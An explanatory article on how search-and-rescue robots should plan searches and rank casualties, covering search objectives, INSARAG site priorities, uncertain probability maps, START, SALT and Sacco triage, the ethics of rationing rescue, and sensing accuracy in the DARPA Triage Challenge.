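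The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from one small map, and in several settings two drones found fewer casualties than one. But the drop from 80% to 5% is too large to dismiss, and it has a clear cause. An instruction to cover at least a set amount using as few resources as possible gives the drone no reason to do more than the minimum.

Their main objective has a subtler flaw. Within a single plan, a second visit to a place earns the same reward as the first, although Bayes' rule implies it should earn much less. The software corrects the map only before making the next plan.

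None of the objectives in these tests includes a casualty's chance of survival, and neither does the one in *GLIDE*. Its ground robot visits the casualties a drone has detected in the order that takes the least travel time, so it can reach a lightly hurt person near the start of the route before someone further on who is bleeding heavily. Mugford and Gammell chose detection time because the chance of survival falls with time, especially in cold water. Detection time is a good substitute for lives saved when one person is overboard, but it works less well when there are many casualties with different injuries.

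### A street or a building

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot has 60 minutes of battery for searching, after setting aside what it needs to return. It can search a street in 20 minutes, with a 0.9 chance of detecting each person there. The street holds eight lightly hurt people, whose chance of survival rises by 0.02 if the robot finds them, and two severely hurt people, whose chance rises by 0.3. Or it can search a collapsed building, which takes the full 60 minutes, and it finds no one unless it finishes. The building holds three people. The robot has a 0.5 chance of detecting each of them, and finding a person there raises that person's chance of survival by 0.6.

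| | Street | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Expected people found | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.9 × (8 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.68 | 0.5 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.90 |
| Lives saved per minute | 0.034 | 0.015 |

A robot that maximises the number of people found searches the street, where the expected number is nine, against 1.5 in the building. A robot that maximises lives saved per minute also searches the street. But the battery lasts long enough for only one of the two searches, and searching the building is expected to save more lives in total, 0.90 against 0.68. The street has the higher rate per minute only because the rate leaves out the 40 minutes of battery remaining after that search, which are useless here because the robot cannot finish searching the building in that time.

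If the battery lasts 80 minutes, the robot can search both places and save an expected 1.58 lives, so it only has to choose which to search first. Starting with the street delays the building by 20 minutes, while starting with the building delays the street by 60. If the survival gains shrink at the same percentage rate in both places, the street should come first. The building should come first only if its gains shrink more than about 2.3 times as fast as the street's. Ranking the places by lives saved per minute therefore gives the right order when there is time for both and the gains shrink equally fast, although it gave the wrong answer with 60 minutes.

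It is also a good guide when there are many short jobs. If there were three such streets next to one another, the robot could search all of them in 60 minutes and save an expected 2.05 lives, more than twice as many as in the building. A planner therefore has to compare whole routes, because scoring each place separately and taking the highest score can wrongly favour either a short search or a long one.

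Some commanders might not want to maximise the expected number of lives saved. Suppose the three people in the building are together, so the robot finds either all of them or none, while it detects each person in the street independently. The chance of saving at least one life is then about 47% in the building and 54% in the street. A commander who most wants to avoid saving nobody would choose the street. That choice would save about 0.2 fewer lives on average, but calculation alone cannot settle which goal is better.

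### How rescue teams rank collapsed buildings

The INSARAG guidelines, which international rescue teams follow, use no probabilities. The 2020 edition requires teams to complete every site with confirmed living casualties before moving to sites that may have some. Sites with more casualties take priority over those with fewer. The guidelines consider the chance of survival only if coordinators need more information to rank sites, and then only roughly. Coordinators can look at the building's use, size, materials and pattern of collapse, and at its voids, since people are more likely to survive in a space big enough to crawl through than in one where they can barely move.

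This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by expected lives saved. Suppose one site has a single confirmed living casualty, and another is a school that collapsed during lessons with 20 children missing, each with a 30% chance of being alive inside. If everyone would gain equally from rescue and the digging took equally long, the school would be worth six times as much. But the guidelines give a collapsed school in session as an example of a site with "possible" casualties, so the single person comes first, and would even if 200 children were missing.

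Such a rule stops crews from digging for half a day where nobody is alive. It is also easy to apply consistently, which the guidelines call the key to triage. About 90 international teams went to Türkiye after the 2023 earthquake, and they could hardly have agreed on a percentage for every building.

INSARAG (2024) describes how the first assessment teams in Hatay reported far more living casualties within easy reach than the international teams could handle. The team leaders unanimously agreed to start with sites that would take up to four hours, instead of the 12 hours in the guidelines. They also stopped filling in the assessment forms, because the paperwork would have slowed the rescues. A team can finish three four-hour sites in the time it takes to finish one 12-hour site, so when there are plenty of short jobs, it usually saves more people by doing those first. The change meant that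 people at the slower sites had to wait longer. The review does not estimate how many lives were saved or lost because of it.

Some teams also told the reviewers that sites with possible casualties may have seemed less important because they were harder to assess. INSARAG's *GRG Items and Current Status* (2025), a working list for revising the guidelines, includes a proposal to split that category in two and another to "include probability assessment of survival". The list showed only question marks for the second proposal's status. According to INSARAG's website (2026), the new edition launched in July and will replace the 2020 edition on 1 January 2027.

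The guidelines rank places to dig, but a robot's job comes before the digging, so it should not simply copy their order. Rescuers will dig anyway where they know someone is alive. The robot can still help there by showing exactly where the person is, but it can often make a bigger difference at a site with possible casualties. If it finds someone, the site moves to the top of the list, and if it finds nobody after a good search, a crew can go elsewhere. A robot that maximises lives saved might therefore start with the sites that the diggers leave until later. This works only if a crew is free to act on what the robot finds. With every team in Hatay busy on four-hour sites, one more confirmed casualty deep in a concrete building might not have changed anything for hours.

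### When the probabilities are guesses

Nobody at a disaster site knows that the chance of detection is 0.5 or that being found raises someone's chance of survival by 0.6, so a commander could fairly object that the formula makes guesses look like measurements. A fixed ranking also relies on guesses but leaves them unstated. Putting confirmed casualties first, for example, amounts to treating any number of possible casualties as worth less than one confirmed casualty.

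Many decisions don't need exact figures. In the 60-minute example, the building remains the better choice as long as the three people are at least 76% likely to be there. If they are certainly there, either the chance of detection can fall to 0.38 or the survival gain to 0.46 before the street becomes the better choice. The commander only has to judge whether the true values are above or below these thresholds. If several guesses are too optimistic at once, though, the margin disappears quickly. A 90% chance of presence and a detection chance of 0.4 would each be acceptable alone, but together they reduce the building's value to 0.65 lives, just below the street's.

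Dantas and colleagues tested what happens when the probability map is wrong, using simulations. They compared random errors, which make some places look better and others worse, with bias, which shifts the map consistently in one direction.

| Map used by the planner | Casualties found |
|---|---|
| Exact | 52% |
| Moderate random error | 48% |
| Moderate bias | 45% |
| Large random error | 41% |
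| No map (all places equally likely) | 38% |
| Large bias | 20% |

Even a map with large random errors was slightly better than no map, because the truly promising areas still tended to stand out, but a heavily biased map was much worse. So guesses can be useful if their errors are random, but a planner needs some protection against bias.

Bias of that kind could arise after an earthquake. A map built from emergency calls would show few casualties where the phone network had failed, which may be where the damage is worst. Robots guided by the register of residents would search apartment blocks on a weekday morning, when many people are at work or school. Dantas and colleagues advise assuming that all places are equally likely if the information is highly questionable. A less drastic precaution would be to reserve part of each flight for areas the map rates as unpromising, which might reveal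 mistakes in the map.

Failed searches correct a bad map over time, but only if the assumed detection rate is right. In the stairwell example, if the camera detects people 40% of the time but the planner uses a figure of 80%, the planner will calculate a 17% chance that the casualty is there after one failed search, when the correct figure is 37.5%. The robot will leave for other rooms too early, and the map will show the stairwell as nearly clear. Rescuers overlooked remains in the World Trade Center footage, so an assumed 80% could easily be too high.

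Repeated searches make this worse if they all fail for the same reason. Mugford and Gammell assume that each look at a cell has an independent 78% chance of detecting a person there, so the chance of three misses in a row is about 1%. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for a drone over open water, where waves and light change between passes. In a collapsed building, a slab that hides someone from the camera once will hide them every time. A robot with a microphone or a carbon dioxide sensor would learn more from its second visit than one that takes the same picture again.

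Engineers can measure detection by hiding volunteers or manikins in a training site and counting how many the robot finds. The survival gain is harder to check, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the robot. INSARAG's review of the response in Türkiye called for more research on survival in rubble. Until better figures exist, it would be safer to give the planner a few broad levels of gain than a precise number for each casualty. It would also be safer to have the planner show the commander any case where moving someone up or down a level would change the route.

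## Whom should a robot rank first?

Medics at a large accident have only seconds for each casualty, so they follow a short procedure that sorts people into colour-coded groups, rather than working out how much treatment would raise each person's chance of survival. A robot could follow the same procedure, except for the steps that need hands. Different procedures also put different people first, and better sensors won't settle the moral question behind those differences.

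### START

Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment, or START, is the most widely used procedure in the United States for incidents with many casualties. According to the medical reference site StatPearls, a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in 1983. *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment* (Bhalla, Frey and colleagues, 2015) presents START as a flow chart, in which the rescuer stops at the first step that gives a casualty a colour.

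1. Anyone who can walk is minor (green).
2. If a casualty isn't breathing, the rescuer repositions the head to open the airway. A casualty who then starts to breathe is immediate (red), and one who doesn't is deceased (black). **Needs touch.**
3. Anyone who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. The rescuer feels for a pulse at the wrist, or presses on the skin and times how long the colour takes to return. If there is no pulse, or the colour takes more than two seconds, the casualty is immediate. **Needs touch.**
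5. The rescuer gives a simple command. Casualties who can't follow it are immediate, and the rest are delayed (yellow).

A robot with a loudspeaker, a camera and a radar could attempt the first, third and fifth steps. The second is the most dangerous one to skip. Under START, a casualty who isn't breathing is ranked either first or last, and the only way to find out which is to open the airway. A robot that marked all of them as dead would give up on some people whom a medic could save by tilting the head. It would do better to report the person's position and that they aren't breathing, without assigning a triage colour.

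Skipping the fourth step, the pulse check, causes an error that is harder to notice. Someone who is bleeding internally may still breathe at a normal rate and answer questions, so without the check the robot would put that person in the yellow group. A camera or radar may be able to measure heart rate, but the rescuer wants to know whether enough blood reaches the wrist.

START also assumes that people are free to move. In a collapsed building, an uninjured person with a beam across the legs can't walk, so the procedure rates them at least yellow. Ohta and colleagues estimated that about a third of the people trapped in Kobe had no injury, so the first step would sort trapped people badly even if the robot carried it out perfectly.

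### SALT

A US committee of doctors, ambulance staff and public health officials later tried to replace the country's many local triage systems with a single guideline. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2008) reports that the committee compared nine systems, found too little evidence to adopt any of them, and combined parts of them into a new one called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, and treatment or transport).

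The medic first calls out to everyone at once, asking those who can walk to go to a meeting point, where they will be examined last. The medic then asks the others to wave. Those who wave or move purposefully are examined second, and those who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as heavy bleeding, are examined first. These groups set only the order of examination, because START treats walking as proof of a minor injury and the committee didn't want to do the same.

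A robot could do this sorting with a loudspeaker and a camera. Deaf people, small children and people with mental disabilities may not respond, and so may be ranked first by mistake. The committee accepted this because there would be few of them and the medic would soon see the error. A robot is likely to make this mistake more often, because rubble muffles the loudspeaker and hides people's hands, and people may not speak the language it uses.

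At each casualty, the medic then gives any quick treatment that could save a life. This means stopping major bleeding, opening the airway, giving a child two rescue breaths, releasing trapped air that is compressing a lung, or injecting an antidote. **All of these need touch.** Only afterwards does the medic choose a category. A casualty who still isn't breathing is dead. For the others, the medic asks four questions:

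- Does the person obey commands or move with a purpose?
- Is there a pulse in the wrist or another limb? **Needs touch.**
- Is the person breathing without distress?
- Is any major bleeding under control?

If all four answers are yes, the medic classes the casualty as minimal if the injuries are minor and delayed if they are not. If any answer is no, the medic has to judge whether the person is, in the words of Mayo Clinic's *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, "likely to survive given current resources". Those likely to survive are classed as immediate, and the others as expectant.

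The order of these steps matters for a robot. A medic who puts a tourniquet on a bleeding leg may then rate that casualty as delayed, because the bleeding has stopped. A robot that can only watch must answer no to the fourth question, so it will rate the same person as immediate. That rating is correct as a request for help, but it differs from the one a medic would have given after treatment. A list that mixes ratings from robots and medics should therefore show who made each one.

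Bhalla and colleagues applied both of the medics' sorting procedures to hospital records and found that each missed many seriously injured people.

### The Sacco method

START and SALT can put thirty casualties in the red category without ranking them. The Sacco Triage Method, named after the mathematician William Sacco, ranks casualties and changes the ranking according to how many people the ambulances can take. *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) describes a version for soldiers. This version scores each casualty from 0 to 4 on three measures, for a total between 0 and 12.

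| Points | Breaths per minute | Heartbeats per minute | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 1–9 | 1–40 | Arm or leg bends slowly or stiffens when the medic causes pain |
| 2 | 36 or more | 41–60 | Pulls away from pain |
| 3 | 25–35 | 121 or more | Reaches for the source of the pain |
| 4 | 10–24 | 61–120 | Obeys a command |

Navin and colleagues used hospital records from Pennsylvania to estimate the chance of survival at each score. They also asked 11 trauma care experts how quickly the score would fall if the casualty had to wait. The method then solves

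maximise Σ P(s,t) · V(s,t)

where V(s,t) is the number of people with starting score *s* who leave in period *t*, and P(s,t) is their chance of survival if they leave then. The number who leave in any period can't exceed the places in the vehicles, and the number sent with a given score can't exceed the number of casualties who have it. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that a computer solves in seconds. It resembles the planning problem for a search robot, with ambulance places instead of battery time.

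The figures for gunshot wounds show why the most badly hurt don't always go first.

| Score now | Chance of survival now | Score after 30 minutes | Chance of survival then | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 8 | 71% | 0 points |
| 7 | 54% | 5 | 23% | 31 points |
| 5 | 23% | 3 | 7% | 16 points |
| 3 | 7% | 2 | 4% | 3 points |

A half-hour wait reduces the chance of survival most for someone with a score of 7, so that person leaves first. The person with a score of 3 is in much worse condition, but their chance is already so low that waiting reduces it little. The order can also change during the response. If the journey takes 90 minutes, casualties who score 7, 6 or 5 have priority in the first half-hour. After an hour, people who started at 9 or 8 have priority, because those who started lower have probably deteriorated too far.

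In simulations, Navin and colleagues compared the Sacco method with START, which sends all the immediate casualties before any of the delayed ones. The simulated casualties were 60 people with penetrating wounds. Half were badly hurt, with scores of 2 to 4, and the rest had scores of 6 to 8. When vehicles could take 20 people every half-hour, the Sacco method saved an expected 17 lives, compared with 10.5 to 12 under START. When vehicles could take only six, it saved an expected 11, compared with one to four. Under START, the few places went to people who were unlikely to live, while those with better chances got worse.

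These gains are probably overstated. The simulation scores both methods using the same survival and deterioration figures that the Sacco method optimises, so START could not have scored higher. The deterioration figures come from expert opinion, and the three researchers work for ThinkSharp, the company behind the method. Lerner and colleagues also note that the records behind earlier versions came from ordinary injuries rather than mass casualty events. Even if the true gains are smaller, the simulations do show that ranking casualties only by severity can waste scarce transport.

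Few medics use the method, partly because of the calculations. A robot can do those easily, but it would have trouble with the third measure. To score a casualty who doesn't obey commands, the medic pinches a fingernail or rubs the breastbone and watches the reaction. Suppose a drone measures 30 breaths and 125 heartbeats a minute, and the casualty doesn't respond to its voice. The first two measures give six points, and the third could add zero to three. If the casualty has a gunshot wound, their chance of survival is then between 37% and 83%, so the drone can't tell whether they need to be among the first treated or can safely wait half an hour.

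The three methods compare as follows.

| Check or action | START | SALT | Sacco | Needs touch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or waving on request | Yes (walking) | Yes | No | No |
| Breathing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obeying a command | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heart rate | No | No | Yes | Not with suitable sensors |
| Pulse at the wrist, or return of skin colour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Response to pain | No | No | Yes | Yes |
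| Opening the airway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping major bleeding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A robot that only observes can't complete any of them. It can do the first pass and tell the medic which checks are still missing.

### One medic and three casualties

Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide what the ranking is for. Suppose three people are lying in a car park and the only medic has time to treat one.

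| Casualty | Survival without help | Survival with help | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Four simple rules give different answers. The last column adds up the survival chances of all three people.

| Rule | Whom the medic treats | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in survival | B | 1.75 |
| Worst off first | C | 1.45 |
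| Best chance after treatment | A | 1.40 |
| Equal lottery | Anyone | 1.53 |

The rule that picks A is a mistake, but it is easy to build into software. If a programmer tells a robot to prefer casualties with a good chance of survival, the robot will send the medic to someone who would almost certainly have lived without help. The other three rules have serious defenders.

Treating B saves the most lives. According to Lerner and colleagues, medics normally do everything they can for each person, but in a mass casualty event they must aim for the best result for the greatest number. People also have a self-interested reason to choose this rule. If three people agreed on it before the accident, without knowing who would be A, B or C, each would have a 58% chance of survival, compared with 48% if the medic always treated the worst off.

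However, people know some things about themselves in advance. Someone who is old or already ill will often gain less from treatment than a healthy person with the same injury, so this rule would regularly rank them lower. That gives them a reason to reject it that a healthy person doesn't have.

Treating C first follows the principle, used in emergency departments, that the person in greatest need has the strongest claim to care. *Triage in Medicine* lists "sickest treated first" as the method for when people arrive one at a time and there is plenty of care for the sickest, and "best possible outcomes first" for when casualties arrive in groups and care is short. Less urgent patients in a well-staffed hospital usually lose only time by waiting, but in the car park, treating C first cuts B's chance of survival from 80% to 40%.

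A compromise is to give extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. The medic would then treat C only if a given gain for C counted more than four times as much as the same gain for B, since B's gain is four times as large. Few people could say whether they would weight C's gain by more or less than four, but a robot that ranks casualties this way needs a specific number. The choice of rule matters less as more help arrives. Two medics would treat B and C under either the largest-gain rule or the worst-off rule.

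### Tossing a coin

The case for a lottery comes mainly from the philosopher John Taurek's essay *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people who each need a fifth. He denied that the number of people alone obliges anyone to save the five, though most people would. He reasoned that each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers five deaths. He wrote that he was "inclined to treat each person equally by giving an equal chance to survive", and would toss a coin. Philosophers still disagree about whether he thought everyone else should do the same.

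Tossing the coin saves three people on average, while giving the drug to the five saves five. John T. Sanders, a critic of Taurek, points out that the argument still leads to a coin toss when the choice is between one person and ten billion. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, rejects the all-or-nothing choice between counting and tossing a coin, and argues that the numbers matter but don't always settle the question.

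*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that the position leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose a robot can save D alone, E alone, or E and F together. On Taurek's view, the robot has no reason based on numbers to prefer E and F to D, or to prefer D to E. Yet saving E and F is plainly better than saving only E, since F also lives and nobody loses anything. A robot willing to switch whenever neither option seemed better could go from saving E and F to saving D, and then to saving E alone, leaving F to die for no benefit.

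A follower of Taurek can reply that having no reason to prefer one option isn't the same as being willing to swap it for another. That reply may work for a person, but it doesn't help a planner that scores every option. If saving D scores the same as saving E, and also the same as saving both E and F, then saving E alone must score the same as saving both. Taurek's view therefore can't be turned into an ordinary objective, and a robot could follow it only by drawing lots between groups.

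Equal chances of treatment don't produce equal chances of survival either. If the medic in the car park drew lots, A would have a 92% chance of surviving, B 53% and C 8%. Making those chances as equal as possible would mean always treating C, as the worst-off rule does.

Drawing lots is more useful for breaking ties. Stand-off sensing will often be too imprecise to rank one casualty above another, and software with no other instruction may choose the nearest one or the first on its list. If people near the road are always chosen in such ties, the robot is favouring them for no medical reason. Choosing at random does not reduce the expected number of lives saved when the gains and travel times are equal. When one casualty is much closer, saving time is a good reason to go there first.

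### Fault and status

Under the First Geneva Convention (1949), only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded in war are treated, so an injured enemy may come before a comrade. START, SALT and the Sacco method have a similar effect in civilian disasters, because their criteria do not include who caused the accident or how important anyone is. Even if B had caused the crash in the car park, B would still gain most from treatment.

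There are good practical reasons to ignore guilt in triage. A medic can't establish who is guilty in thirty seconds, and a wrong guess may kill an innocent person. But many people find this policy hard to accept in clear cases, such as an attacker who lies wounded among the people he shot.

Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023), in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, tested how strongly people feel about fault when the rescuer is a robot. They ran seven experiments with a total of 3,752 participants and a web survey of about 19,000 people. In the basic story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water, and a human or robot lifeguard only has time to save either the fisherman or the two drunk boaters. Participants judged the lifeguard's decision on a seven-point scale. The lifeguard always saved someone, whereas most earlier research had let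 the robot do nothing, which makes it hard to tell whether people dislike the choice or the inaction.

In the first experiment, participants rated a robot about one point higher for saving the innocent fisherman than for saving the two drunk boaters. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and could have been chance. The web survey covered only robots and found a much larger gap, with scores of 6.3 for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the boaters. When the crash was caused by an engine fault instead, the scores were 4.9 and 5.1, so the preference for saving two people over one was very weak.

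Later experiments separated the effect of fault from the effect of numbers by making the fisherman the drunk one in some versions. Participants still preferred the lifeguard to save the innocent, whether one person or two. They were harshest on a robot that saved a drunk fisherman and let two innocent people drown, rating it about 0.7 points below a human who did the same. When both sides were equally to blame or equally innocent, participants preferred saving two and were again harsher on a robot that saved one.

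Status had a far smaller effect than being drunk. In a version with only one boater, participants' approval of saving the fisherman was about 0.4 points higher when the story described the boater as upper-class and wealthy.

The main finding, that people care about fault, held in samples from Finland, the Czech Republic and several English-speaking countries. The finding that people judge robots more harshly than humans is less certain. The effect was small, didn't appear in every experiment, and was absent in one experiment for a simple drone that only followed its programming. The later experiments used a human-like android, and most rescue robots look more like the drone. The web survey was open to anyone, always presented the drunk version first, and had no human lifeguard for comparison.

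The story is also far simpler than a real disaster. Fault is obvious, rescue always works, and the largest group has two people. Sundvall and colleagues caution that the number of people saved might matter more in a choice between five people and one. Approval ratings also don't show which choice is right. An agency whose robots ignore fault should still expect anger if one of them helps a drunk driver before the family he hit, and would be wise to explain the rule publicly beforehand.

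### Giving up on someone

With only one medic in the car park, C might be expectant. Lerner and colleagues wanted this category so that medics could focus on people they had a better chance of saving. They meant it to be temporary. Medics should return to expectant casualties often, change their category when more help arrives, and comfort them in the meantime.

The guideline lets a first responder who finds the judgement too hard mark the person as immediate instead, until someone more qualified arrives. That is a sensible default for a robot too, because its measurements on a first pass are incomplete and it can't know what care is available unless somebody tells it. A mistake would also be hard to discover. If a robot wrongly marks someone as expectant and nobody comes, the person dies, and the robot's judgement appears correct in the record.

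The default can waste a medic's time. If a robot marks twenty people as immediate and ten of them are beyond help, a medic who treats them in random order will spend half the time on people who will die anyway. In the open, a quick human check largely solves this. Lerner and colleagues cite about 30 seconds for a START assessment, so checking all twenty would take ten minutes plus walking time. Inside a collapsed building, it might take an hour to reach a single person. A medic outside could instead make the triage decision from the robot's pictures and measurements, and send the robot back later to check for changes.

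A robot can therefore help a medic decide whether to assign the category, without assigning it itself. It can report that a casualty takes six breaths a minute, hasn't moved for ten minutes and doesn't respond to a voice, and flag the case for the medic. It shouldn't drop that person from the list or move them to the bottom by itself, because either would have the same effect as the label. Software that sorts casualties by expected gain will move such people to the bottom unless its designers prevent it.

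### Search order is already a ranking

All these rules apply only to people the robot has found, so who gets treated first also depends on its search route. If it finds C an hour after B, the medic has probably treated B by then, whichever rule the robot uses.

People who are easy to detect have an advantage. Suppose a robot passes through a building every ten minutes, with a 90% chance per pass of detecting a man who is shouting and a 30% chance of detecting an unconscious woman under a layer of dust. On average, it will find him after 11 minutes and her after 33. These averages assume that each pass is an independent chance, which is optimistic in rubble.

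Silent casualties are often the ones in most danger. Under SALT, medics go first to people who don't respond, which works where the medic can see them, as in a car park. A robot that follows voices through a dark building will reach the same people last. Maximising expected lives saved doesn't fully correct this, because the expected number depends on the chance of detection. If two places have equal search times and equal gains from finding someone, the robot goes first to the one where detection is easier. That may well save the most lives, but it makes the quieter person wait, and the commander should know that the planner works this way.

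A robot's starting point also affects whom it finds first. Brandão and colleagues (2020) imagine a drone that searches for casualties and delivers medicine from a base in the centre of a city. Many students live near the base, so the drone mostly finds young people, who are more likely to survive than the older residents further out. It finds many people but does badly at reaching those at greatest risk, even though nobody programmed it to favour the young. Planners would need data on who lives where to correct the route, and the drone's flight path could then reveal some of that private information.

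Few researchers have looked at such questions. A scoping review from 2021 searched five databases for papers on the ethics of rescue or disaster robots. Only six of the 429 results met its criteria, including the paper by Brandão and colleagues. All six were published in 2008 or later. The review sorted the papers' concerns into seven themes: fairness and discrimination, false or excessive expectations, the replacement of workers, privacy, responsibility, safety and trust. Fairness was the most common, appearing in four papers. Only one paper examined actual deployments, and most of the others relied on scenarios or simulations.

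There are probably more relevant papers than the review found, because it left out books, reports and anything not in English. Its search also required the phrase "rescue robot" or "disaster robot", so it could have missed work on drones or triage that didn't use either phrase. Even so, there is strikingly little research, given that these robots may affect who lives.

Harbers and colleagues (2017) warn that a robot between a medic and a casualty can make triage harder, and that people who overestimate a robot may rely on it for tasks it can't do. A medic who trusts a ranked list too much could forget that it covers only the people the robot detected. A safer display would show unsearched areas alongside the casualties, with an estimate of how many people might still be in those areas. Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2018) point out that even the order in which a robot reports casualties can be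 unfair, since rescuers may start at the top.

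## How accurately can robots triage people today?

Before a robot can rank casualties, it has to measure how badly each one is hurt, usually without touching anyone. In a staged test in 2024, robots from a team that finished fourth out of 11 got 53% of the medical findings right. Teams have since competed in harder conditions and alongside medics, but the organisers' later scores combine accuracy with speed, so they can't be converted into a percentage of correct findings.

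### Pulse and breathing

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and changes its colour, too slightly for the eye to notice but enough for a video camera to detect. It also moves the chest slightly, which radar can measure. Breathing moves the chest much further and changes the temperature of the air around the nostrils, which a thermal camera can detect.

*A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of these methods for the University of Pennsylvania's entry in the DARPA Triage Challenge. Volunteers wore chest straps that recorded their true pulse and breathing while they lay, sat, moved about or covered their chests with their arms.

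The software reads a pulse from skin colour by finding the person in the picture, picking out the skin and tracking the image's green channel for ten seconds, because blood strongly absorbs green light. This method often took about 45 seconds to give a result and frequently failed when the robot had no clear view of skin, so the team left it out of the competition.

A ready-made neural network for the same job seemed to do better. Its readings looked reasonable beside those from the chest straps, and the team used it in the 2024 event. Further analysis suggested that it tended to output 72 to 78 beats a minute whatever the person's real pulse was. The fault was hard to spot because that is a normal pulse for a healthy volunteer at rest. The same output could be dangerous for a casualty whose heart was racing from blood loss, because it would make their pulse look normal.

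In 2025 the team switched to radar, partly because it had to work at night. Radar gave promising results when people sat still, but any larger movement could mask the heartbeat, so the robot first asked them through a loudspeaker not to move. The software searches for a heartbeat at around 60 to 180 beats per minute, so the robot might miss a slower pulse.

Breathing is easier to measure. The thermal camera's readings agreed with a chest strap's about 90% of the time when the person's breath and face were at least 5°F (about 3°C) warmer or cooler than the surrounding air. The method fails in air close to body temperature, and it needs a clear view of the face. When it gave no result, the robot used radar instead.

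Radar software normally looks for breathing at 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute. START ranks anyone above 30 breaths a minute as immediate, so a filter limited to that range would miss the people the breathing-rate check is meant to find.

### Wounds, bleeding and alertness

To find wounds, the Pennsylvania team used foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data that other developers can adapt to a narrower job. One of them takes a photograph and a question, such as whether there is an injury to the torso, and answers yes or no. Another marks anything in the picture that matches a word like "wound" or "blood", and separate software works out which part of the body is closest. The team collected pictures of about 500 casualties, played by volunteers and manikins in injury make-up, to adapt its models. These were the best results on its own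 test pictures:

| Finding | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|
| Head wound | 83.5% |
| Eyes open or closed | 80.6% |
| Torso wound | 74.6% |
| Arm injury | 68.7% |
| Leg injury | 64.2% |
| Severe bleeding | 50.5% |

These figures slightly overstate accuracy, because the team used the same pictures to pick the best of three models for each finding. Even so, the result for severe bleeding was no better than chance. That is a serious weakness, since DARPA (2024) named bleeding and airway injuries as the signs that teams most needed to identify quickly and accurately. Severe bleeding may be hard to detect partly because a photograph doesn't show how fast a person is losing blood, and the blood may be underneath the body or soaked into dark clothes.

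The robot photographs each casualty from two angles and reports an injury if the model answers yes for either picture. This catches wounds visible from only one side, but a single mistaken yes causes a false report, so the system tends to overtriage.

To assess alertness, the robot plays instructions and records the person's reply. Software transcribes the reply and checks whether it makes sense, while a camera tracks the person's joints over three frames to detect movement.

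Darkness mainly affects ordinary cameras. At night, the team's robots merged bursts of photographs taken at different exposures to bring out detail, but they couldn't get the ten seconds of usable video that the pulse network needs. Radar and thermal cameras work without light, and radar also works through smoke and most clothing, but neither can reveal a wound under a jacket. The software of the drone that located people for the ground robots treats sightings within two metres of each other as the same person, so it could count two casualties lying side by side as one.

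### The DARPA Triage Challenge

DARPA launched the competition in November 2023 and held its main events each autumn from 2024 to 2026. The first two took place at a training site in Perry, Georgia, and the final at Disaster City in Texas. Volunteers and manikins served as casualties, and teams sent in drones, ground robots or both to find and assess them. The volunteers wore chest straps and location trackers, so the organisers could check each report as it came in.

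The courses became harder each year. The competition's programme manager, the physician Jeremy Pamplin, presented the following plan (Pamplin, in *DARPA Triage Challenge*).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties per course | 9–18 | 18–30 | Up to 50 |
| Conditions | Daylight, good visibility | Darkness, smoke, dust | Changing light, smoke, a rubble pile, several floors |
| Hidden casualties | None | Some partly hidden | Some completely hidden |
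| Behaviour of casualties | Still, well apart, condition stable | Some close together or walking, condition changes | Close together, condition changes, medics present |
| Robots per team | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Autonomy | Not required | Preferred | Required |

The events didn't follow the plan exactly. One team reports that some casualties in 2024 were partly under debris or inside vehicles. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page, full autonomy was already required at the 2025 event, but Hughes and colleagues describe a system in which a person told the robot when it was in the right position to start measuring.

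Getting the robots to work was a large part of the 2024 contest. Eleven teams made three runs each, and 13 of the 33 runs scored zero, according to the results in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*. The research organisation Battelle came first with DART (Drone-Assisted Rapid Triage). The Pennsylvania team, PRONTO, scored in only one of its three runs.

### Filling in what the sensors miss

Team Chiron, mainly from Carnegie Mellon University, finished fourth in 2024 and published a detailed breakdown of its results. It used three four-legged robots and two drones. Separate groups built the software detectors for bleeding, wounds and other signs, and each detector gave its conclusion without a confidence estimate. The detectors often produced no output and sometimes contradicted one another.

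Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, describe how the team combined the detectors using a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to their effects, for example a head wound to closed eyes. Each item in the diagram has a table of probabilities that depends only on the items with arrows leading to it, which the formula calls its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete description of a casualty:

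P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ)

The team had no suitable data to calculate the probabilities from, so it interviewed three emergency medicine experts and turned their answers into numbers. Strong links, such as that between a severed leg and severe bleeding, got probabilities between 0.8 and 0.95. Moderate links got 0.4 to 0.6, and weak ones stayed close to the baseline. The experts then reviewed a draft, and the team adjusted it by hand.

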